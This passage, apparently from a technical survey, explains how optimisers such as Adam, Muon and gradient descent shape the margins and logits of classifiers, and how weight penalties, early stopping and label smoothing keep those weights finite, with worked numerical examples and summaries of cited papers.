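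If ε is positive, the weights converge to a different direction. As training continues, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so the denominator in Adam's update becomes nearly constant and Adam takes steps proportional to the gradient. Earlier work had shown that Adam then converges to the direction that maximizes the Euclidean margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this change takes for small ε and decaying learning rates.

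Adam's updates become gradient-like when the training loss has fallen to roughly the size of ε. With the common default of 10⁻⁸, this happens when the smallest gap is around 18. By then the weights have grown large in the direction that favors the maximum-coordinate margin. Turning them toward the Euclidean margin requires a movement of comparable length, which is slow because growth is now logarithmic, as in gradient descent. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a time proportional to the square of log(1/ε), but the time to approach the Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε.

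They tested this on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 input dimensions. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, the weights had covered less than a fifth of the distance between the two margins when the updates were already strongly gradient-like. For practical run lengths, the maximum-coordinate margin may therefore describe Adam better than its true limit does. The theory assumes that each step uses the whole training set, and it does not cover constant learning rates.

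Training on one example at a time can also change which margin Adam maximises. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) describes datasets on which per-sample Adam converges to the direction that maximises the Euclidean margin, even without ε. On other datasets, it maximises a margin whose norm depends on the data. But sign descent with momentum reaches the maximum-coordinate margin at any batch size.

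### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, limits the size of its steps in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. It does this by orthogonalising the gradient matrix, which keeps the directions in which the matrix acts but sets all its non-zero stretching factors to 1. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved that Muon with exact orthogonalisation maximises the spectral margin of a linear model.

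Exact orthogonalisation takes a lot of computation, so implementations divide the matrix by its norm plus a small ε, then apply a polynomial to it, usually five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version ends at the same margin as gradient descent for two-class linear models if the learning rate is small enough. (The Frobenius norm is the ordinary weight norm of a matrix.) Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, the division no longer normalises it. For a very small matrix, the polynomial's output is almost proportional to the input, so the steps become ordinary gradient steps.

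Their simplest example has one training input, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice as large as the second, and exact Muon makes them equal. Over 500,000 updates with positive ε, practical Muon approached gradient descent's ratio of 2. Setting ε to zero did not produce exact Muon's ratio of 1. With the standard polynomial and five iterations, the ratio is between 5/9 and 3/4, which maximises neither margin.

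The default ε is 10⁻⁷, so this return to gradient descent happens only when gradients are extremely small, and many real training runs may never reach that point. Wu and colleagues also showed that exact behaviour can be recovered in theory, for example by using a simpler polynomial and slowly increasing the number of iterations during training.

Gronich and Vardi (2026) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, for deep networks, Adam without ε tends to KKT points of the maximum-coordinate margin problem, and exact Muon tends to KKT points of a margin problem that uses the largest spectral norm of any layer. They omit ε because it is usually negligible throughout real training, and Fan and Szepesvári's time scales support that choice when ε is small.

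The proof assumes two classes, a decaying learning rate and a weight direction that converges with a positive margin. It covers smooth activations such as squared ReLU but not ordinary ReLU. As with gradient descent, a KKT point need not have the largest margin.

### Are logarithmic rates too slow to matter?

A 1/log t rate may be of little use for describing real training runs, which end after a finite number of steps. In the two-example model above, the smallest distance comes within 1% of its maximum only after t ≈ 10¹². More generally, Shamir (2020) showed in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* that if the best achievable margin is γ, the 1/log t bound guarantees a positive margin on every example only after a time exponential in 1/γ. For γ = 0.01, that time is on the order of e^100 or more.

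Shamir's reply is that a classifier can generalise well without being close to the maximum margin. The same two-example model had already reached 96% of its maximum at t = 1,000. Shamir proved a general result of this kind for linear models whose inputs have length at most 1. It applies to gradient descent and SGD, but the argument is simplest for gradient flow from zero with the loss e^(−g):

1. After time T, the average loss ℒ is at most 1/(γ²T).
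2. The weights are never more than twice as long as any vector that achieves an equally low loss. The maximum-margin direction achieves it at length log(1/ℒ)/γ, so the weight norm is at most 2 log(1/ℒ)/γ.
3. Since the average loss is ℒ, only a few examples can have a loss far above ℒ. Most gaps are therefore not far below log(1/ℒ), and dividing them by the weight norm gives distances not far below γ/2.

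For example, with γ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, at least 99% of the training examples have a distance above 0.025, which is a quarter of the best achievable margin.

From this Shamir derived a bound on the test error of about 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of training examples. Once T exceeds m, further training barely changes the bound. Under the bound's assumptions, a classifier does not overfit badly while its direction is still settling, and this guarantee does not depend on the slow final approach to the maximum margin. However, the bound is for linear models and assumes that a single linear classifier separates all possible data with margin γ, so it does not cover mislabelled examples.

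The slowness also depends on the learning rate, because at a fixed rate the steps shrink with the gradient. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed taking larger steps for the exponential loss by dividing the gradient by its size. This improves the rate of margin convergence from 1/log t to log t/√t. Later analyses of normalised gradient descent, summarised by Fan and Szepesvári, improved the rate to 1/t.

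Lyu and Li found a similar effect in their MNIST networks. After 10,000 passes, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 with the fixed learning rate and about 0.0012 with the rising one, nearly seven times as large.

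## Raising the correct logit versus lowering the others

A logit gap can widen because the correct logit rises, the wrong logit falls, or both. Explicit claims that raising the correct logit is harder than lowering the others are rare. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) come close in *Weak-Driven Learning*, a study of language models, which treat every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary as a class. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning already makes the correct token's logit large, so further gains are unlikely to come mainly from raising it further.

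The claim may be true or false depending on whether "harder" refers to the loss, the size of the weights, the optimiser's steps or the computation inside the network.

### The loss depends only on the gaps

Raising the correct logit of (2, 0, 0) by 1 gives (3, 0, 0), while lowering both wrong logits by 1 gives (2, −1, −1). Both changes reduce the loss equally, from 0.24 to 0.095, because the results differ only by the same amount added to every logit.

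Cross-entropy favours raising the correct logit over lowering a single wrong one. Lowering only the second logit to −1 reduces the loss to 0.17, and lowering it without limit reduces the loss only to 0.13, because the third class still has some probability. Raising the correct logit widens the gap between it and every other logit.

Measured logits are also hard to interpret because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters, by mixing the logits of an earlier, weaker version into the training loss. The correct logit averaged 36.10, against 35.88 after ordinary fine-tuning, while the mean of the wrong logits was 0.90 instead of 2.09. They interpret this as mostly suppression of wrong tokens, though they do not treat it as causal proof. But if we added 1.19 to every logit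 of the new model, the wrong logits would average 2.09, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and the correct logit would be 1.41 higher.

Comparing the model before and after the mixing stage also suggests a common shift in the logits. The mean logit fell from 2.87 to 0.97, but the length of the logit vector after subtracting its mean changed by less than 1%. The average top probability fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. Most of the drop in the mean therefore probably had no effect on the predictions.

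The mean wrong logit is a poor guide to the loss, because almost all of the remaining loss comes from a few wrong tokens whose logits are close to the correct one, and these barely affect the mean. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones is 33.8. If every wrong token in the vocabulary of about 150,000 had that gap, their combined probability would be less than one in a billion.

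### When every logit can move freely

Suppose each logit is an adjustable parameter of its own. There are ten classes, and the correct logit has to exceed each of the others by 10. The following solutions all have the same loss, about 0.0004:

| Correct logit | Each wrong logit | Mean logit | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | −5 | −4 | 250 |
| 0 | −10 | −9 | 900 |

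If the correct logit is a, the sum of squares is a² + 9(a − 10)², which is smallest at a = 9. For K classes and a gap of g, the smallest-norm solution is

correct logit = g(K − 1)/K, each wrong logit = −g/K

With two classes, the correct logit rises as much as the wrong one falls. With 50,000 classes and a gap of 10 between the correct logit and the others, the correct logit rises by 9.9998 and each wrong logit falls by only 0.0002. Lowering many logits takes larger parameters than raising one, so the claim that raising the correct logit is harder is false if "harder" means needing larger parameters.

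Gradient descent from zero also produces this split, without any penalty on the norm. The gradient's entries for the logits sum to zero, so the correct logit's entry equals in size all the wrong logits' entries combined. With ten classes and equal wrong logits, each step raises the correct logit nine times as much as it lowers each wrong one. When the gap reaches 10, the correct logit is 9 and each wrong logit is −1.

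The same proportions hold for an output matrix with fixed activations h. A gradient step adds −η(q_j − p_j)h to row j, which changes logit j by −η(q_j − p_j)‖h‖². The sum of the rows never changes, so if the rows sum to zero at the start and the layer has no biases, the mean logit stays at zero for every input, even if earlier layers change h.

Under gradient descent, lowering many logits can be the slow part of training. Yadav, Xie and Li (2026), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, analyse a model that has one free logit per token and learns how often each token occurs. The target frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. With 10,000 tokens and all logits starting at zero, the first gradient step raises the most common token's logit about 1,100 times as far as it lowers the rarest token's. They proved that at a fixed learning rate, the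 number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a given small error grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens. Sign descent moves every logit by the same amount, and the number of steps it needs grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of tokens.

In this model every token has a positive target probability, so each gap between logits has a finite best value. Unbounded growth of these gaps is therefore not why the model learns rare tokens slowly.

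### Equal steps push the mean logit down

In the ten-class example, sign descent from zero raises the correct logit by η at each step and lowers the other nine by η. When the gap reaches 10, the logits are +5 and −5, with a mean of −4. Gradient descent's solution of +9 and −1 becomes the same numbers after a common shift of −4, so both optimisers arrive at identical probabilities. (These splits come from working through the two update rules by hand, not from a published experiment.)

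Adam behaves like sign descent here as long as its constant ε is negligible. The correct logit's gradient is always nine times as large as each of the others, but Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so all ten logits move by the same amount. Half of the gap between the correct logit and each wrong one comes from the correct logit rising and half from the wrong one falling, so raising a single logit is no harder than lowering one. The mean logit falls because nine logits go down and only one goes up.

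Training on small batches can strengthen this effect. A token absent from a batch has a target of zero there, so sign descent lowers its logit by a full step, however rare the token is. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a batch of 64, at most 64 logits can rise and at least 9,936 fall, so the mean logit drops by at least 0.98 of a step. The noise in small batches also affects how well sign descent learns the token frequencies. In tests with 10,000 tokens, Yadav and colleagues found that sign descent reached a lower loss than SGD when the batch size was 32,768, but a higher loss when it was 64 or 1,024.

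Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss neither pushes the mean logit down nor brings it back if it drifts. An optimiser that treats logits unequally can therefore move the mean a long way, and in large language models very negative logits can cause training to fail. Weight decay counteracts this drift because it shrinks weights whether or not they affect the loss.

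### Computing when to push

In these examples the correct class is known in advance. A network also has to compute from the input which logits to move, and lowering the incorrect logits can have an advantage in that step.

The networks in this example are built by hand rather than trained. Each receives three different numbers and has to give the position of the largest. A hidden unit ReLU(x_i − x_j) is positive exactly when number i is larger than number j.

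One design lowers each number's logit by the total of its lost comparisons:

z_j = −Σ_(i≠j) ReLU(x_i − x_j)

For the input (5, 3, 1), the logits are (0, −2, −6). No other number exceeds the largest, so its logit stays at zero. A number's logit is negative if even one other number exceeds it. One hidden layer can compute all of these logits.

Raising only the winner's logit takes more computation, because a number has to win all its comparisons to be the largest. The first number's logit should rise only when x₁ exceeds the maximum of x₂ and x₃. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center, uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b to explain how networks compute maxima. Applying it here gives the signal

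ReLU(x₁ − x₃ − ReLU(x₂ − x₃))

For (5, 3, 1) this equals 2, and the signals for the other two numbers are zero, so the logits are (2, 0, 0). The formula needs two hidden layers because it has one ReLU inside another.

A single hidden layer of ReLU units cannot produce such a signal exactly. Each unit's output bends along an entire plane in the space of inputs, so a sum of these outputs cannot bend along only half of a plane. The signal for "x₁ is the largest" has to bend along only the half of the plane x₁ = x₂ where both numbers exceed x₃, because where x₃ is the largest, the signal has to be zero on both sides of the plane.

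But a classifier doesn't have to raise only the winner. It can raise each logit by the total of its won comparisons:

z_i = Σ_(j≠i) ReLU(x_i − x_j)

The input (5, 3, 1) now gives (6, 2, 0). The answer is always right, because a larger number wins its comparisons by more. The runner-up's logit also rises, but by less. With weights of the same size, the gap between the top two logits is 4, compared with 2 in the design based on lost comparisons, and the loss is 0.02 instead of 0.13. For n numbers, the gap is n − 1 times as large as in that design.

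If each comparison gives only 1 or 0, the two designs are equivalent. Counting wins gives (2, 1, 0), and subtracting losses gives (0, −1, −2), which is 2 lower in every entry.

The task doesn't require comparisons. Copying the inputs to the logits gives (5, 3, 1), which already ranks the largest number first. Harder tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number, do require them. Raising one logit alone therefore takes the extra work of checking every comparison at once, which isn't needed to raise the correct logit above the others.

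#### When a network has only some of the comparisons

Lowering has a clearer advantage when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, equal to 1 when x₁ > x₂ and 0 otherwise, and that all orderings of the three numbers are equally likely. When the unit is on, the second number cannot be the largest, but the first is the largest only two-thirds of the time, because the third may be larger.

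With all logits at zero, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. If the unit lowers the second logit, the loss falls towards log 2, or 0.69, and keeps falling as the weight gets larger. If the unit raises the first logit instead, the best increase is log 4, about 1.39, which gives a loss of 0.87. Beyond that, the extra loss when the third number is the largest outweighs the reduction when the first is. A network that does both can approach a loss of 0.64.

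If a number loses one comparison, its class is ruled out whatever the other numbers are, so increasing the weight on that comparison keeps reducing the cross-entropy loss. A number that wins one comparison may still lose another, so the network must combine several comparisons to identify the correct class. When a network has too few units to make every comparison, lowering the logits of losing classes can therefore reduce the loss more than raising the logits of likely winners.

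This advantage depends on the task. Suppose a network sorts words into ten categories and has one hidden unit per word. Each unit identifies the correct category, so one output weight of 10 raises the correct logit by 10. Producing the same gaps by lowering the other nine logits takes nine weights of −10, which increases the sum of squared weights from 100 to 900.

Other tasks suit a mixture of raising and lowering. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) describes a model trained to output the largest of k integers, so its classes are the integers' values rather than their positions. If the inputs are 2, 5 and 7, the 7 rules out every smaller answer, but no input is large enough to rule out 8. The network can handle this by raising the logits of the numbers that are present. If it raises the logits of larger numbers by more, it doesn't need to lower any. This is an observation about the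 task, and Wu's model may work differently.

In the hand-built network for two numbers that ARC analyzed, each unit has an output weight of +1 for one logit and −1 for the other, so every active unit raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount. With two classes, this equal split also gives the smallest weight norm for a given difference between the logits.

### When classes outnumber hidden dimensions

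Unlike free logits, the logits of a language model cannot move independently, because the last hidden layer typically has a few thousand dimensions or fewer, while the vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more. Every logit is computed from the same activations h, so changing h to raise one logit also raises the logits of tokens whose output rows point in similar directions.

Suppose h has two dimensions and the ten output rows, each of length 1, point in equally spaced directions around a circle. If h points along the correct row and has length s, the correct logit is s and the two neighbouring logits are about 0.81s. For the correct class to lead its neighbours by 10, s must be about 52.4. The neighbours then have logits of 42.4, and the class on the opposite side has a logit of −52.4. If the logits could be set freely, 9 for the correct class and −1 for each of the others would give the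 same smallest gap.

Lowering a competitor's logit runs into the same difficulty. Moving h directly away from a neighbour's output row lowers the neighbour's logit by 1 per unit of distance, but it also lowers the correct logit by 0.81. The difficulty arises in both cases because the classes being separated have similar output rows, so it isn't evidence of a general difference between raising and lowering logits.

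*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* shows how overlap between token patterns can raise wrong logits in a trained network. The network had to spread probability evenly over a small set of chosen tokens, using far fewer hidden dimensions than there were tokens. Training gave each token a sparse pattern of hidden units, much like a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that stores sets using overlapping patterns. The units in the chosen tokens' patterns were active, and each token's logit depended on how much of its own pattern was active. Occasionally, the active units covered the whole pattern of a token outside the set. That token then received about as much probability as the chosen ones, and tokens whose patterns were almost fully covered received smaller amounts.

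With more dimensions, the overlap matters less for the most likely tokens. A low-dimensional hidden layer cannot produce every possible distribution over a large vocabulary, but *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026) gives theoretical bounds under which even a random output matrix can represent accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

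### The common enemy effect

The output rows of language models often drift in the same direction. Many models also use these rows as the tokens' input vectors (embeddings), an arrangement called weight tying. When the embeddings share a large component, their directions differ less and become less useful for comparing meanings.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) credits Biś and colleagues (2021) with an explanation called the common enemy effect. At each training step, the gradient pushes the correct token's embedding along h and every other embedding along −h. A typical token is incorrect far more often than it is correct, so almost all embeddings move away from h together, as if from a common enemy.

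Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this explanation leaves out the size of the pushes. The downward push on each wrong token is proportional to its probability, and together these pushes exactly cancel the upward push on the correct token. Under SGD, with or without momentum, the mean embedding therefore stays where it started.

Adam breaks this balance by dividing each embedding's averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the squared-gradient averages during training and found them roughly proportional to how often each token occurs. A token 100 times rarer than another therefore gets steps about ten times larger for the same averaged gradient.

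For example, suppose the correct token is common and gets a push of 0.9h, while nine rare tokens each get a push of −0.1h, so the pushes sum to zero. If Adam makes the rare tokens' steps ten times larger relative to the common token's, the downward pushes total −9h, while the upward push is only 0.9h. Adam also enlarges the upward push when a rare token is correct, but the two effects do not generally cancel over a training run.

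Adding the same vector δ to every embedding adds δ·h to every logit. This common shift doesn't change the loss at the output, so the loss produces no gradient there to undo it. With weight tying, however, adding δ also changes the model's inputs.

#### Coupled Adam

The proposed remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces the separate running averages with their mean over the vocabulary. In each hidden dimension, every token's embedding then has the same effective learning rate, so their updates again sum to zero. Unlike SGD, Coupled Adam still adapts the overall step size to the size of the gradients.

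Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared it with ordinary Adam in language models of 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters, changing the optimiser only for the embeddings. The table gives the length of the mean embedding as a fraction of the average embedding length, where zero means no collective shift.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative mean, Adam | Relative mean, Coupled Adam | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
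|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Coupling removed most of the shift in every model, which is strong evidence that Adam's unequal scaling causes most of it. The embeddings also represented meaning better. In the smallest model, after 20 billion training tokens, the correlation between embedding similarity and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57.

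The effect on prediction was much smaller and not always beneficial. The two largest models had a higher loss with Coupled Adam when the amount of data was close to the optimum for their training compute. With four times as much data, Coupled Adam gave them a lower loss, but only by 0.001 to 0.002. Each of these large runs was done only once, so differences this small could be noise. The smaller models had three runs per setting and showed clearer gains at 20 billion tokens.

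SGD also keeps the sum of the output gradients at zero, so it can be used to check the explanation. In the 125-million-parameter model with 20 billion tokens, using SGD for the embeddings reduced the relative mean to 0.02. With a tuned learning rate, the loss was 3.00, between Coupled Adam's 2.97 and ordinary Adam's 3.03. Eliminating the shift is therefore not enough to get the lowest loss, and the adaptive step size seems to help as well.

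Some shift remained even with Coupled Adam, especially in the largest model with the most data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, because gradients from the input side do not have to sum to zero, but they did not test this. They applied weight decay only to the linear layers, not the embeddings, so the experiments do not show how much of the drift ordinary decay would have prevented.

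## The finite optimum created by a penalty on the weights

Take the model with one weight and one example again, where the logit gap equals w. An L2 penalty changes the objective to

log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w²

The objective is lowest where the slope of the penalty cancels that of the loss:

λw = 1/(1 + e^w)

As w grows from zero, the left side rises and the right side falls towards zero, so there is exactly one solution. For λ = 0.01, the solution is w ≈ 3.36, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.966. For λ = 0.0001, it is w ≈ 7.23, which gives a probability of 0.9993.

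With λ = 0.01, a weight of 2 is below the optimum, because the loss pulls it up with a strength of 0.12 and the penalty pulls it down with only 0.02. At a weight of 5, the upward pull is only 0.007 and the downward pull is 0.05, so the weight shrinks.

For larger w, the right side is close to e^(−w), and taking logarithms gives

w + log w ≈ log(1/λ)

Since log w changes slowly, the optimal weight grows roughly as log(1/λ). Making the penalty 100 times weaker, from λ = 0.0001 to 0.000001, raises the weight only from 7.23 to 11.38, because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the weight grows.

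With many examples and weights, the weight norm at the optimum still grows no faster than logarithmically in 1/λ. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) considers two-class linear models with inputs of length at most 1 and a best achievable margin of γ. If λ is below γ², the weight norm at the optimum is at most (√2 + log(γ²/λ))/γ.

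They also studied how long training takes to reach the optimum. With an ordinary learning rate, the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/λ. For small enough λ, a much larger learning rate reduces this to about 1/√λ, though the weights may first overshoot the optimum by a wide margin before the penalty pulls them back. But if the learning rate is far above 1/(λ log(1/λ)), training almost never converges. Without a penalty, gradient descent on separable data works with any fixed learning rate, because there is no finite optimum to overshoot.

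### Stopping early instead

Stopping training at a finite time also keeps the weights finite, even without a penalty. In the one-weight model, gradient flow from zero reaches 6.90 at t = 1,000, and the optimum for λ = 1/1,000 is 5.25. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this comparison for smooth convex losses. If gradient descent starts from zero with a small enough learning rate η, the weight vector after t steps is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the optimal vector for λ = 1/(ηt), and the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees.

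The same paper shows why finite weights matter when labels are noisy. In its setting, the classes overlap, but a linear model can still separate the training set because the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. If training continues forever, the test loss goes to infinity. With a well-chosen stopping time, the test loss approaches the lowest achievable value as the training set grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues note that the proof adapts easily to an L2 penalty.

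### A weak penalty and the maximum margin

When a model has several weights, the penalty can affect their direction as well as their size. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the optimal weights of a linear model on separable data approach the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction.

The proof first shows that the weights grow without limit as λ goes to zero, because the loss could not approach zero if they stayed bounded. It then compares two directions at the same weight norm, where the penalties are equal, so only their losses differ. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the smallest distance to the boundary is 0.10 for the first direction and 0.09 for the second. At a large norm s, the total loss is at most 1,000·e^(−0.10s) for the first direction and at least about e^(−0.09s)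 for the second. The first direction is certain to have the lower loss once e^(0.01s) exceeds 1,000, which happens at s ≈ 691.

The optimum would reach that norm only if λ were below 10⁻³⁰. This is a worst case, in which all 1,000 examples lie at the smallest distance in the better direction and only one does in the worse direction. Still, the limit may apply only to penalties far weaker than anyone uses.

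The argument holds only if the loss falls quickly as the gap grows. If the loss were 1 divided by the gap, an example at distance 0.09 would have only 1.11 times the loss of one at 0.10, however large the weights became. Rosset and colleagues give such polynomial losses as cases where the maximum margin is not guaranteed.

The two examples used earlier, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 2), show how the direction depends on λ. With the losses summed, the optimum satisfies

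λw₁ = 1/(1 + e^(w₁)) and λw₂ = 2/(1 + e^(2w₂))

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 1.98 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.610 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 0.832 |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 4.23 | 0.585 | 0.863 |
| 0.000001 | 11.38 | 6.33 | 0.556 | 0.874 |
| Limit at 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.894 |

A weak penalty thus fixes the size of the weights and leaves their direction close to the maximum-margin direction. As λ shrinks, the weights approach that direction as slowly as they did under gradient flow. At λ = 0.001, their direction is about half a degree from the one gradient flow reaches at t = 1,000.

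With more than two classes, the limiting direction maximises the smallest gap between the correct logit and any wrong logit across all examples. In a linear model, the penalty also makes the rows of the output matrix sum to zero at the optimum, because subtracting a nonzero average row from every row leaves the loss unchanged and reduces the penalty.

A different penalty leads to a different margin. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, studied an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. For a single example with input (2, 1), the L2 penalty gives weights in the direction (2, 1). The L1 penalty makes only the first weight nonzero, because each unit of that weight adds 2 to the gap, while each unit of the second adds 1.

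### A strong penalty

When the penalty is strong, the weights are so small that the model gives every example a probability near one half. Each input then enters the gradient with a coefficient near 1/2, so the optimum is close to the sum of the inputs divided by 2λ. At λ = 100 in the table, this is (1, 2)/200.

Examples far from the boundary therefore count as much as those close to it. Adding a third example at (3, 1) does not change the maximum-margin direction, but it changes the direction under a strong penalty from (1, 2) to (4, 3). For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin show that a strong penalty makes the boundary parallel to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average input is closer.

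One experiment used support vector machines to classify pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 3,000 training images per class and a penalty strength λ ranging over eight powers of ten. The hinge loss of these machines behaves like cross-entropy when the weights are very small or very large. Weak penalties gave the lowest training error, and strong ones gave the largest average distance between the images and the boundary. The test error was lowest at intermediate penalties, so neither the weak-penalty limit nor the strong-penalty limit gave the best classifier.

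### Deep networks

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, extended the weak-penalty theorem to homogeneous networks of any depth and width. As λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimum approaches the largest value the network can achieve. For a network of degree L with weight norm ‖θ‖ and normalised margin γ, the objective is roughly

e^(−γ‖θ‖^L) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

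At a given norm, the direction with the largest γ has the lowest objective.

This conclusion is stronger than the one for gradient flow without a penalty, which guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem. But the theorem describes the global minimum, and training may not find it. In the earlier network with one active and one inactive unit, the penalty shrinks the inactive unit, so the active one still has to fit both examples alone. Wei and colleagues proved that training reaches the global minimum, but only for two-layer networks of infinite width trained by gradient descent with added noise.

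They also compared a penalty of λ = 0.0005 with no penalty in a finite two-layer network, trained on 200 synthetic examples from large initial weights. Over 20 trials, the penalty gave a larger normalised margin and higher test accuracy. Both versions fitted the training set within the first 50 of 20,000 training steps.

The theorem is useful because a maximum-margin problem is often easier to analyse than training itself. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) uses it this way to study networks that learn modular addition with several inputs.

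Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, considered models that add up the outputs of several homogeneous parts of different depths. As the allowed weight norm grows, the best solution drops the shallowest parts if the rest can fit the data, because deeper parts produce larger outputs from the same large norm. For example, with a norm of 10, a single weight multiplies its input by 10, while a chain of three equal weights multiplies it by (10/√3)³, or about 192.

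Depth also changes the size of the optimum. Suppose the gap is the product of a hidden weight w₁ and an output weight w₂, both positive and both under the same penalty. For a given gap g, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, and it is then 2g. The objective becomes log(1 + e^(−g)) + λg, which has its minimum at

g = log(1/λ − 1)

With λ = 0.01, each weight is 2.14 and the gap is 4.60, compared with 3.36 for the one-weight model. If λ is 1/2 or more, both weights are zero at the optimum. Similarly, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves that, for some ways of scaling a two-layer ReLU network with its width, the all-zero network is the only minimiser once the network is wide enough.

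### Why the penalty must cover every layer

If the penalty applies only to the output matrix, larger hidden-layer weights can offset it. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, dividing the output matrix by 2 and multiplying the hidden-layer weights by 4 doubles the logits and reduces the penalty to a quarter. On separable data, this step lowers both the cross-entropy and the penalty, and repeating it brings both arbitrarily close to zero. The objective has no finite optimum because no finite weights make it exactly zero.

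Giving the layers separate penalties λ₁ and λ₂ in the two-weight model makes the dependence explicit. The cheapest way to produce a gap of g now costs √(λ₁λ₂)·g, so the best gap is

g = log(1/√(λ₁λ₂) − 1)

A small penalty on the hidden weight is enough to make the optimum finite. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01, the best gap is 6.9. As λ₁ goes to zero, the best gap goes to infinity, however large λ₂ is.

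Under gradient flow, penalizing only the output weight makes the hidden weight grow faster than it would without a penalty. Suppose both weights start at 1 and λ₂ = 0.01. By t = 1,000,000, the hidden weight is about 43 and the output weight about 0.23, so the gap is 9.9. Without a penalty, both weights would be about 4.2 and the gap about 17. The penalty shrinks the output weight, which holds the gap down and makes the gradient fade more slowly. The hidden weight therefore keeps growing, roughly as the fourth root of time.

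The same problem can occur with squared error. *Deep Limits of Residual Neural Networks* (2018) gives an example in which an unpenalised output weight and bias can become arbitrarily large together while the fit stays perfect.

Penalizing only the output layer is enough to make the optimum finite if the earlier layers are frozen, because the model is then linear in the weights that still train. The output biases don't need a penalty either if every class occurs in the data, since raising one class's bias lowers the loss on that class's examples but raises it on the others.

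*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) shows that applying weight decay to both layers of a two-layer ReLU network is equivalent to limiting the length of each hidden unit's incoming weights and putting an L1 penalty on the output weights. This follows from the same rescaling, which allows each unit's size to be split between the two layers in the way that makes the penalty smallest.

### Penalties on the logits

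Label smoothing limits the logits through the targets instead of the weights, so every logit gap has a finite best value. If it spreads a share ε of the target probability evenly over all K classes, that value is

log(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is 4.5 for 10 classes and 9.1 for 1,000.

Label smoothing depends only on the gaps between logits, so it doesn't limit how far all the logits can shift together. The z-loss used in some language models penalises the squared log-sum-exp of all the logits, which limits this shift but not the gaps. Neither label smoothing nor squared error bounds the weights of a deep network.

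*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) treats label smoothing as one of a family of methods that add a convex penalty on the logits to cross-entropy. Each example then has its own finite target, and training pulls all the logits of a class towards that target. An L2 penalty instead applies to the weights, which all examples share. In the two-example model, a logit penalty gives both examples the same gap, whereas the L2 penalty with λ = 0.01 gives gaps of 3.36 and 4.48.

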